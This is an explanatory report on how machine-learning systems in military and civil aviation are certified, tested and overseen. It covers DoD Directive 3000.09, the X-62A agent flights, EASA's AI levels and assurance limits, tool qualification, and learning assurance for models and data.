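The United Kingdom relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who produced the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. People had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork.

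The authority now writes the rules and certifies aircraft types, but duty holders accept the risk of flying them. These are named officers in the chain of command who are personally responsible for the lives at risk, and they must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder is typically an experienced aviator with no knowledge of machine learning, so the argument about a neural network has to make sense to someone with that background. The Nimrod safety case is a warning, because its readers knew a good deal about aircraft and still missed the gaps in it.

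JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, added a policy specifically for AI in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, including software not used in aircraft, and makes senior officers in each major organisation responsible for its use. Teams must consider ethical risks as well as safety. The policy applies in addition to the aviation rules, so a learned function in a British military aircraft must satisfy both.

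Elsewhere in Europe, national authorities certify military aircraft, and the European Defence Agency helps them use similar criteria. Its *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follow MIL-HDBK-516C, which should make it easier for one country to use another's evidence.

The European Defence Agency's work on AI is less advanced. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes an annex that defines dozens of properties and suggests how to measure some of them. For reliability, the proposed tests use data like the model's training data, slightly different data and deliberately misleading inputs. Other tests check whether the model recognises unfamiliar data and estimates its own confidence well. Several definitions come from civil work, either EASA's concept paper or the draft industry standard. Applicants can use the annex's vocabulary, but it doesn't give them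 a means of compliance. Its entry for certification is a one-sentence definition with no reference or metric.

### Review of weapons and autonomy

A 1977 treaty requires most European states, including the United Kingdom, to check that any new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined the treaty but requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. Lawyers conducting these reviews consider, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a learned target recogniser, the answer to the first question depends on how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and under what conditions, so the lawyers need the same performance data as the engineers.

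The US also has a separate policy on autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, although people often describe it that way.

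Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They look for evidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it, that it will stay within its time and area limits, and that people can stop it.

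Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack. The exemption for defensive systems makes sense because a missile may arrive in seconds, but operators in these situations have very little time to correct a mistake, as in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

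Breaking Defense described the 2023 revision of DoD Directive 3000.09 as mostly a clarification. It added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to advise programmes on whether they need a review, but no major new limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that officials and commentators still routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

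The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Military standards on interface design provide some of the detail. Because the requirement covers only trained operators, a weapon could meet it and still be unsafe for a qualified soldier who has not been trained on it.

The text may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions,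 which goes further than a civil operational design domain. Another clause would prevent a supplier from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That protection could be important if the system is a language model that its developer updates often.

### Operational test

Federal law describes operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Operational testing examines the operator more directly than any of the other US decisions. An ordinary crew may be unable to work around a confusing display that a test pilot or company engineer could handle. But if the manufacturer has trained the trial crew for a month, the result applies only to crews with similar preparation.

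The services' test agencies run the trials. For major programmes, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plans and reports on the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. These programmes may not go beyond low-rate production until the director has submitted this report. The director cannot veto a weapon, so an official may still buy it after a bad report, but cannot easily claim not to have known about the problems.

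In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has published frameworks for testing a model, its integration into a larger system, and how people work with it. These documents help a programme plan its tests but contain no general pass mark for a neural network.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), suggests a checklist for test leaders to complete before they write the test strategy. One item is whether the programme has defined the limits of the hardware. If it has, the testers work up to those limits, and if not, they test until the hardware fails. Another is whether there is a procedure for replacing the model. If there is none, they ask for a demonstration of retraining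 and redeployment during live testing. The list also covers whether future users helped to write the requirements.

This should help testers who are new to AI. But the score measures how carefully a team worked rather than how well its model performs. The FAA has the same complaint about the draft industry standard. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to try out their checklist, which is not official guidance.

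### Learned agents in the X-62A

The best-known flights in which machine-learning agents flew a fighter took place in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose it for an air combat programme. Several teams used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated dogfights, and the agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022.

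The X-62A's design meant that nobody had to prove an agent correct before it flew. An agent sent its commands through the computer that normally makes the X-62A behave like another aircraft. Automatic safety trips disconnected this computer if the aircraft exceeded set limits, and a safety pilot could disconnect it at any time. The pilot could then fly the aircraft as an ordinary F-16. The agents also had to follow the training rules for human pilots, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft.

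In 21 flights up to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, trying new versions in simulation before loading them into the aircraft. This pace would have been impossible if every change had needed the full DO-178C process. The team could work this quickly because the safety argument rested mainly on the limits, the trips and the pilots, which stayed much the same while the agents changed.

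In September 2023 an agent flew an aircraft against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes within about 600 metres. The Air Force has not said publicly who won, but it reported that the safety pilots did not have to switch off the agent during the dogfights.

These flights showed that learned agents can control a fighter in close combat while following safety rules. There were too few flights to provide strong evidence about rare failures. The flights also reveal little about how ordinary operators would perform, because the people on board were highly qualified test pilots whose main task was to watch the agent. A squadron pilot with other work to do might take longer to notice a problem.

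Saab and the German company Helsing used a similar approach in 2025, when Helsing's Centaur agent flew a Gripen E fighter in exercises at longer range. A safety pilot was again on board. The Gripen's design keeps flight-critical software separate from tactical software, so a bad decision by the agent could lose the simulated fight without disabling the flight controls.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

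The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany its fighters, so there is no safety pilot on board to take over. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 respectively. MIL-HDBK-516C applies to them as it does to crewed aircraft, except that the requirements for keeping a pilot alive do not apply, and safety depends more on the radio link and on what the aircraft does if it loses that link.

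The Air Force has kept flight software separate from mission software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits, while mission software determines where it goes and what it does. A government-owned set of interfaces connects the two, so that one company's mission software can run on another's aircraft. In early 2026 the Air Force had Collins Aerospace's mission software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on the Anduril one.

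If the flight software is separate from the mission software, a service can in principle clear the flight software once and change the mission software often. This works only if the flight software blocks every dangerous command. Weapons review and operational testing still have to cover the mission software after each significant change, because flight software can block a turn that would break the wing but cannot easily block a safe turn towards the wrong target.

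The Air Force is therefore clearing these aircraft gradually in 2026. It approves particular configurations for test flights, then adds manoeuvres, mission software and weapons. It does not appear to have published the certification basis for either prototype, or the evidence it would need before one flew regularly in civil airspace. It intends a person to decide whether to fire. If it later allowed an aircraft to select and engage targets by itself, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 would normally apply.

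The person giving orders to an uncrewed aircraft may be a fighter pilot in another aircraft, who is probably not an expert in machine learning. The Air Force has set up an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base to work out how pilots and uncrewed aircraft should operate together. Its findings will matter as much as the flight tests, because a pilot who is busy flying has little attention left to supervise a second aircraft, let alone four.

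### Decision-support tools

Some of the most consequential military models run outside aircraft and weapons. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Examples include automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with some independence. The Maven system finds and labels objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

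A staff officer might use a language model to summarise intelligence reports and rank possible targets. The model runs on a server, so no airworthiness authority examines it. An officer makes the final choice, so it is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Without a formal weapons programme, there may be no hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E, and DOT&E may never review the tool. The software will still need a security authorisation to run on a military network, but that process is about protecting data and systems, so an authorised model can still give bad advice.

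The output may still determine what an aircraft attacks. If the model omits the one report showing that a building is now a school, a weapon that has passed every review will accurately hit the school. The officer could read all the original reports, but the tool is meant to make that unnecessary.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026). This assigns blame but leaves open whether the operator had a realistic chance of noticing an error. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not amount to control when AI recommends targets and shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

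*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that links detection, decision and attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap, but the scope of review would be hard to set because the same language model may both draft supply orders and rank targets. Reviewing each use, rather than each model, seems more practical. JSP 936 is closer to this in principle, since it applies to British decision-support tools whether or not they are called weapons.

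The European Defence Agency's annex also includes these tools in its scale of weapon autonomy. At the second level, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person approves it. The annex gives no way to measure whether the person's choice or approval is meaningful.

Suppliers' restrictions used to provide another check. The Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026 it took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). There are good reasons for elected governments, rather than companies, to decide how armed forces operate. But if suppliers cannot set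 limits, the Pentagon's own reviews have to cover the uses that suppliers would have excluded.

### Speed and oversight

Military authorities accept risks that civil authorities do not, mainly because delays can also cause deaths. Airlines can keep flying with their existing equipment, which is very safe, if EASA takes another year over a landing aid, but soldiers may spend a year under drone attack without a weapon that is still awaiting approval. Opponents are also developing AI, and NSPM-11 accuses earlier administrations of slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

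This argument is strong for urgent equipment but weaker for a peacetime planning tool, and it assumes that the new system works. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software.

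Some critics want weapons reviews to be quicker without reducing their number. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) note that battlefield technology changes faster than military institutions, and look for ways to make reviews work under those conditions. A reviewer who joins a project early can ask for the right data while the team is still collecting it. If the review begins when the weapon is finished, missing data can delay the work by months.

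Faster reviews need people, but the Pentagon has cut the staff who oversee testing. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to reduce its work and staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for other reasons. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, unfamiliar subjects, or both, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

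That last risk undermines the military case for accepting danger. An official can weigh a known risk against the danger of waiting before signing for it. If nobody has looked for the weapon's faults, the official cannot make that comparison, and the commander who receives the weapon cannot plan around the faults.

Fast-track programmes get even less attention. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

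The chief AI office has similar problems. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that it had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division by February. GAO also found 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible-AI plan unfinished in April, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The chief AI office used to report to the deputy secretary of defense and now belongs to the research and engineering organisation. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, described the move as an opportunity to work much more quickly. He was talking about delivering AI, whereas the vacancies are in the division that is supposed to help check it.

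The pressure for speed has continued this autumn. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the services' drone programmes and start operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want acquisition powers like those of a service. The reported milestones include new career fields in robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the nomination of a commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The career fields could eventually give these systems specialist operators. None of the reported milestones covers airworthiness or testing.

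## Deciding what needs approval and how strict it must be

How much evidence an authority wants depends on what the system does, who uses it and what happens when it is wrong. The applicant must settle these points early because later work depends on them. For example, a company that describes its runway detector as a daytime aid needs no night images, but if pilots then use the detector at night, none of the test results apply to that use. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper has the most detailed instructions for these first steps, which start with listing the users and end with assigning an AI level and an assurance level. An applicant in the United States must answer most of the same questions under the ordinary safety rules.

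### Users, tasks and operating scenarios

The applicant begins by listing everyone who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training, qualifications and skills. Specifying "a licensed pilot" rather than "a licensed pilot with a two-day course on this system" commits the applicant to an interface that pilots can use without a course. At this stage EASA asks the applicant only to state these assumptions. The applicant must later provide evidence from trials with users that they are true, and an entry such as "qualified personnel" is too vague to test.

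The applicant then names each user's goals and high-level tasks. "Land on the chosen runway" is a task at the right level, while "read the deviation bar" is too detailed. The applicant must also define the system. On an aircraft, a system is a set of connected items that perform a function. In air traffic management, EU law counts procedures and people as part of the system, along with the equipment. The authority therefore also assesses a controller's ability to work with a learned trajectory predictor. A pilot is formally outside the aircraft system, and the analysis accounts for pilots through assumptions about what the crew will notice and do.

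All this goes into a concept of operations (ConOps), which describes, from the user's point of view, how people will work with the system. It divides tasks between person and machine and sets out scenarios, each a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event. EASA wants scenarios for both normal and degraded operation. For example, if rain covers a runway detector's lens when the aircraft is 100 metres above the ground, the ConOps should describe what the display shows and what the pilot does next.

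EASA also asks applicants to involve user representatives in planning, design, verification and certification, and to document their involvement. The choice of representative matters because a company test pilot, for example, is a poor representative of private pilots who fly 30 hours a year.

### The operational design domain

The ConOps includes the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work. The applicant refines this into an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned part. In its runway example, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather for the system. EASA adds brightness and contrast for the model, whose only input is a camera image.

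The parameters depend on one another, so the domain must define their relations as well as their ranges. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach is about 260 metres up when it is 5 km from the runway. A domain that allowed every altitude at every distance would include positions that no landing aircraft occupies, and the applicant would need data for them. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy, and the relations among them the ontology. The relations are much harder to write down, especially those involving weather.

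*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives a compact ODD for a runway detector. The runway must have distinctive markings, such as a centreline. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, and the cone is defined by set ranges for six parameters. The camera must have an unobstructed view of the whole runway, in daylight and without fog or other bad weather. Engineers could test a detector against this definition, but it excludes many real approaches. Snow can hide the markings, and an aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways may be inside both cones.

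A wider domain is more useful but much harder to cover. EASA expects evidence that there are no gaps in the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small blocks and checking how much data falls in each. Dividing each of the eight parameters in EASA's runway example into ten intervals gives 100 million blocks. Many of those are impossible combinations, which is another reason to work out the relations between parameters first.

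*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), says developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a standard table format. Christensen, Köster and colleagues, also at DLR, would instead derive the ODD from recorded data, because experts who write one by hand often leave it incomplete. But a rare condition that the system must handle may be missing from the recordings, and would then be missing from the domain too. The method looks more convincing as a check on ODDs written by experts.

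### AI levels from 1A to 3B

The applicant next classifies the system by how much authority it takes from the user. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Test that separates it from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Lowest level in Issue 2 |
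| 1B, human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | The system helps the user choose between courses of action |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with any decisions under the user's direction | Full | The system itself decides or acts, and the user can check and override everything |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | The system takes over some decisions, shares an understanding of the situation and can renegotiate who does what |
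| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with little oversight | Limited, after an alert | The user can override only where safety requires it |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | No user takes part in the operation |

In EASA's examples, a system that proposes a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or corrects, is at level 1B even though there are only two options. If the pilot decides to land and the system then configures the aircraft for the approach by itself, the system is at 2A. A virtual co-pilot that discusses a change of plan in ordinary language is at 2B. A person who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert is supervising a 3A system.

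The line between 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA says in its overview of the levels that the user carries out every action at Level 1, but in a later note in the same document it allows some automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. An applicant with a borderline system can follow EASA's rule for doubtful cases and assume the higher level.

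The level applies to the system's full capability. If one function is at 1A and another at 2A, the system is at 2A, and it stays there even when the pilot switches the second function off. EASA also warns applicants against classifying very small functions separately. Nobody supervises each step of an image-processing routine, so the routine could look like advanced automation if classified on its own.

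The scheme in EASA's September conference paper also has a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA's proposed Issue 3 covers Level 3, for which Issue 2 has no objectives.

The AI level affects which of EASA's objectives apply, particularly those on human factors. EASA expects no change to its certification rules for levels 1A to 2A, but thinks level 2B will need new guidance and possibly new specifications.

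### Severity and the limit on learned parts

The applicant assesses how severe an error would be in the functional hazard assessment, which is carried out in the context of the ConOps. The AI level doesn't measure severity. For example, a collision-avoidance system that instructs the pilot to climb or descend would be at about level 1B, because the pilot still makes the decision and flies the aircraft. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong instruction could send the aircraft towards the other one. Conversely, a system could control the cabin lighting with no human involvement and have no effect on safety.

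The US military's software control categories combine control and severity into a single index. EASA keeps the two scales separate, which makes it harder for an applicant to get a lighter assessment just by labelling a system "advisory".

The hazard analysis for a learned part needs extra steps. The applicant must choose performance measures that let engineers estimate how often each kind of error occurs. The applicant must also work out what happens when the input is outside the ODD, list the sources of uncertainty, and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. No amount of data can fully remove aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise.

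The severity of the failure condition then leads to an assurance level. EASA will not initially accept learned parts at level A or B. Machine learning is also excluded from the two strictest software levels in air traffic management. On aircraft, EASA will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D.

EASA says it set this limit because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still have no agreed means of compliance. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. Research so far seems to support roughly this cut-off. In their review of earlier work, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues found demonstrations that machine learning can fit within conventional assurance up to level C, including a classifier for runway signs. They conclude that standard verification methods are insufficient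 above that level. The demonstrations cover only a few selected applications, so level C is not yet routine either.

How much the limit excludes depends on the design of the whole system. Aircraft engineers can often give a part a lower assurance level if independent equipment protects against its errors. EASA forbids such reductions for items inside the learned component, meaning the model and the conventional software packaged around it. But it allows different learned components in one system to have different levels. The wording therefore appears to allow a level C network in a more critical function if a separate backup system contains its errors.

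The 2025 and 2026 drafts keep some kind of limit. NPA 2025-07 has one, though EASA did not name the assurance levels in its statement to Halldale. The proposed Issue 3 may be more flexible. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on a personal website, Issue 3 would let an applicant lower the required assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes flying safer overall. This "net safety benefit" reduction could not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set floor, and a special EASA board would judge each case.

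If EASA adopts that idea, machine learning could become approvable for some functions that now require level B. The idea has merit, because approving a traffic detector for light aircraft with no other warning system might save lives even if it misses some traffic. But the benefit depends on the detector working as well as the applicant claims, which the assurance evidence is supposed to show. Requiring less evidence because of the expected benefit is therefore somewhat circular, unless data from trial operations can support the claim independently.

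### A runway detector as a display and as an autopilot input

EASA's worked example is a landing aid that Daedalean designed for light aircraft. It works by day, in good visibility, on hard-surfaced runways. The pilot picks a runway, and the system shows the aircraft's position relative to that runway and how far the aircraft has strayed from the correct glide path, much as a radio landing system does. The neural network only finds the runway in the image and calculates its geometry. Conventional software prepares the image, smooths the results over time and monitors the camera.

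The user is a pilot who probably knows nothing about machine learning and may not have been trained on this system. EASA classifies the display as level 1A because it gives information without suggesting any action. This classification is open to some doubt because one of the listed functions signals when the pilot should abandon a landing, which looks like decision support. The conventional software produces this signal, but a cautious applicant might still choose 1B.

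Despite the low AI level, EASA assumes the system could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous. The pilot uses the display in clear daylight, so if the screen goes blank, the pilot looks out of the window and lands as usual. A believable but wrong glide path is much more dangerous, because a pilot who follows it could hit the ground short of the runway. The hazard assessment has to treat these as separate failure conditions, and the wrong glide path determines the assurance level.

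On a large aeroplane, a hazardous failure condition normally requires level B, and EASA will not accept a learned part at that level. US guidance for light aeroplanes has accepted level C for the same severity, on the grounds that the strictest standards would make useful equipment too expensive for small aircraft. The same network might therefore be approvable in a four-seater but not in an airliner.

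Now suppose the manufacturer connects the output to an autopilot that lands the aircraft. If the pilot can monitor and override every action, the system is classified as 2A, and with less oversight the classification would be higher. Failures also become more serious. If the network places the runway 40 metres to the left, the autopilot flies there, and close to the ground the pilot has only a few seconds to notice and climb away. That could be catastrophic, which calls for level A on a large aeroplane, and EASA would refuse a network at that level.

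The network has the same weights and test results in both versions, but evidence that might have been enough for a display is far too weak for automatic landing. The detector's ODD is also too narrow, because it covers only good visibility and automatic landing is most valuable in fog. To extend it, the applicant would need new images and perhaps another sensor, since a camera cannot find a runway hidden by fog.

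### Tools on the ground

Much of the machine learning in aviation will be used on the ground. Engineers may use it to write code or documents, mechanics to find cracks in X-ray images, and airlines to plan flights. Waller lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work up to 2027. EASA's general principle for tools in approved organisations, given in September, is that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

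Aviation software engineers already have rules for deciding which tools need formal approval, called qualification, and how strict it must be. Qualification demonstrates that a tool is dependable enough to replace or reduce a check that people would otherwise carry out. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only when the team uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity and does not verify its output in the usual way. DO-330, a companion standard that the FAA recognises in an advisory circular, describes the process. It sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest, and the level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the aircraft software.

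| Level of the aircraft software | The tool's output becomes part of the software | The tool automates one check and the team also drops others because of it | The tool could only fail to detect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 is about as demanding as developing level A software. At TQL-5, the team mainly has to define what it needs the tool to do and test that the tool does it, without examining how the supplier built it.

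A language model that drafts certification documents could fall into several of these groups. Research on this use has begun, for instance in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025). The model needs no qualification if it drafts a test plan that engineers review as thoroughly as a colleague's, or if it writes code that then goes through every normal review and test. But if it compares 2,000 requirements with the tests, reports that every requirement has a test, and the engineers accept this without checking, it has replaced a check and would need at least TQL-5.

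Qualifying a language model would be difficult even at TQL-5. The same request can produce different answers on different days, and a small change in wording can alter the result, so passing a set of tests gives limited assurance about the next document. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it, the tested version may no longer exist. At TQL-1 to TQL-3, the developers would also have to trace the tool's behaviour to requirements, which is equally difficult for a neural network on the aircraft. For now, a company that wants to use such a model has little choice but to check what it writes.

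### Whether people can check every output

The exemption for verified outputs is sensible, but it depends on people carrying out the checks. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that a recorded human approval shows who had the authority to accept a document, not that the document is correct. Research that Tan reviews found that both experts and novices tend to accept what automation recommends, and that training alone does not prevent this. In another study in the review, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The reviewer here is a qualified engineer who may know nothing about machine learning, and experience in aircraft certification apparently does not guarantee that they will avoid such errors.

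Checking every link by hand is difficult in practice. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a model drafts 5,000 links between requirements and tests, and ten of them are wrong. An engineer who spends two minutes on each link needs about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and comes across one wrong link every 17 hours on average. Staying alert for that long is hard when nearly every link is correct, and the company bought the tool to avoid those four weeks of work.

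Omissions are harder still to catch. If a model summarises a thousand test reports and leaves out one failure, the summary may read well, and a reviewer can find the omission only by going back to the original reports. Similarly, if a maintenance tool examines 1,000 X-ray images and marks 40 as possible damage, an inspector who looks only at those 40 won't find a crack that the tool missed in the other 960. Because the tool's output is only partially verified, the tool should need qualification under EASA's principle.

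An engineer who instructs a language model and edits its draft is arguably the author, so a colleague should do the independent review. A second language model is a doubtful substitute because it may well make the same mistake as the first. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between different suppliers.

Checking is much more realistic where a conventional program can do it. An airline can let a model propose a route, then use its existing software to calculate the fuel and compare the route with closed airspace. Tan applies this idea to the structural analysis of part of a wing, dividing the work into 17 units and choosing a suitable check for each. An AI-written program for the part's geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks before use, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Established engineering software did the stress calculations.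 The stress values looked good, but the evidence that the calculation had converged was inadequate, so the procedure withheld a pass and referred the matter to an engineer.

That is a better use of a person's attention than reading everything, though Tan ran the trial on a single component and does not claim that the whole process is dependable. Fixed checks also cover only what someone has written as a precise rule. A program can confirm that every requirement in a certification document has a test result beside it, but an engineer still has to judge whether the test was a sensible one for that requirement, and needs enough time to read both.

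## Evidence that the model was properly built: data, training and installation

After settling the operational design domain and the assurance level, the applicant has to show how it built the model. EASA calls this learning assurance, a set of planned activities that find and correct errors in the learning process so that the trained model performs as required on data it has not seen. When the idea was new, Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's view that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning. EASA considers the main difficulty to be guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample will also work in real operation.

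The framework grew out of EASA's work with Daedalean, which used the company's landing aid as an example. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* credits their first study (2020) with defining learning assurance. A second study took ten months and appeared in May 2021, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021). EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) aimed to cover topics the first study had left out and develop the concept further. The most lasting result is the W-shaped process, which EASA's concept paper and the draft industry standard both use.

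Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side rises through tests of larger and larger parts. Machine learning adds a second V. In the first, the team sets requirements, prepares data, trains the model and verifies it on development computers. In the second, the team converts the model to run on flight hardware and verifies it again on that hardware. Teams go back and forth between these steps, for instance when poor test results show that they need more data.

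### Requirements for the model and the data

A helicopter has no sensor that measures its weight in flight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load. Airbus Helicopters has trained a neural network to estimate the weight during take-off. Its inputs are 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second for about 12 seconds. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's requirements, conversion and testing in unusual detail.

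Nobody could specify the helicopter's weight for every combination of inputs, so the team set statistical requirements, including a mean error below 3% of maximum take-off weight. An assessor can check such a figure, but averages can hide dangerous errors. For example, a runway detector that is right 95% of the time may be acceptable if its errors are small and scattered, but not if they all occur on wet runways. The applicant therefore has to show both the number of errors and how they are distributed.

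EASA also asks for data requirements that cover accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling, protection against corruption, and the independence of the training and test sets. Specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning should review the operational design domain before the team collects data to match it.

Some requirements emerge only during development. The helicopter team expected that it might have to exclude parts of the domain where it had too little data or the network performed badly. It therefore specified a function that marks the estimate as invalid outside set limits. EASA wants the applicant to pass every added requirement of this kind to the people doing the safety assessment, who may otherwise assume that the estimate is always available.

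### Collecting and labelling data

The assessor should be able to trace any item in the final data set back to its source and see every change made to it. Many faults in data come from decisions that seem reasonable. A team might record its training images with a different camera from the one on the aircraft, or take all its data from a single source. Someone cleaning the data may delete an odd measurement as an error when it recorded a rare but real event. The common practice of filling gaps with average values can make difficult cases look ordinary.

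Labels need particular care because supervised learning treats them as correct. If annotators consistently mark the start of the paved surface instead of the runway threshold, where the landing area begins, the network will learn to do the same. If the same people labelled the test images, the network will score very well on the test, but the aircraft will still aim at the wrong place. A review of the labelling instructions might reveal the mistake, but testing on more images labelled the same way won't.

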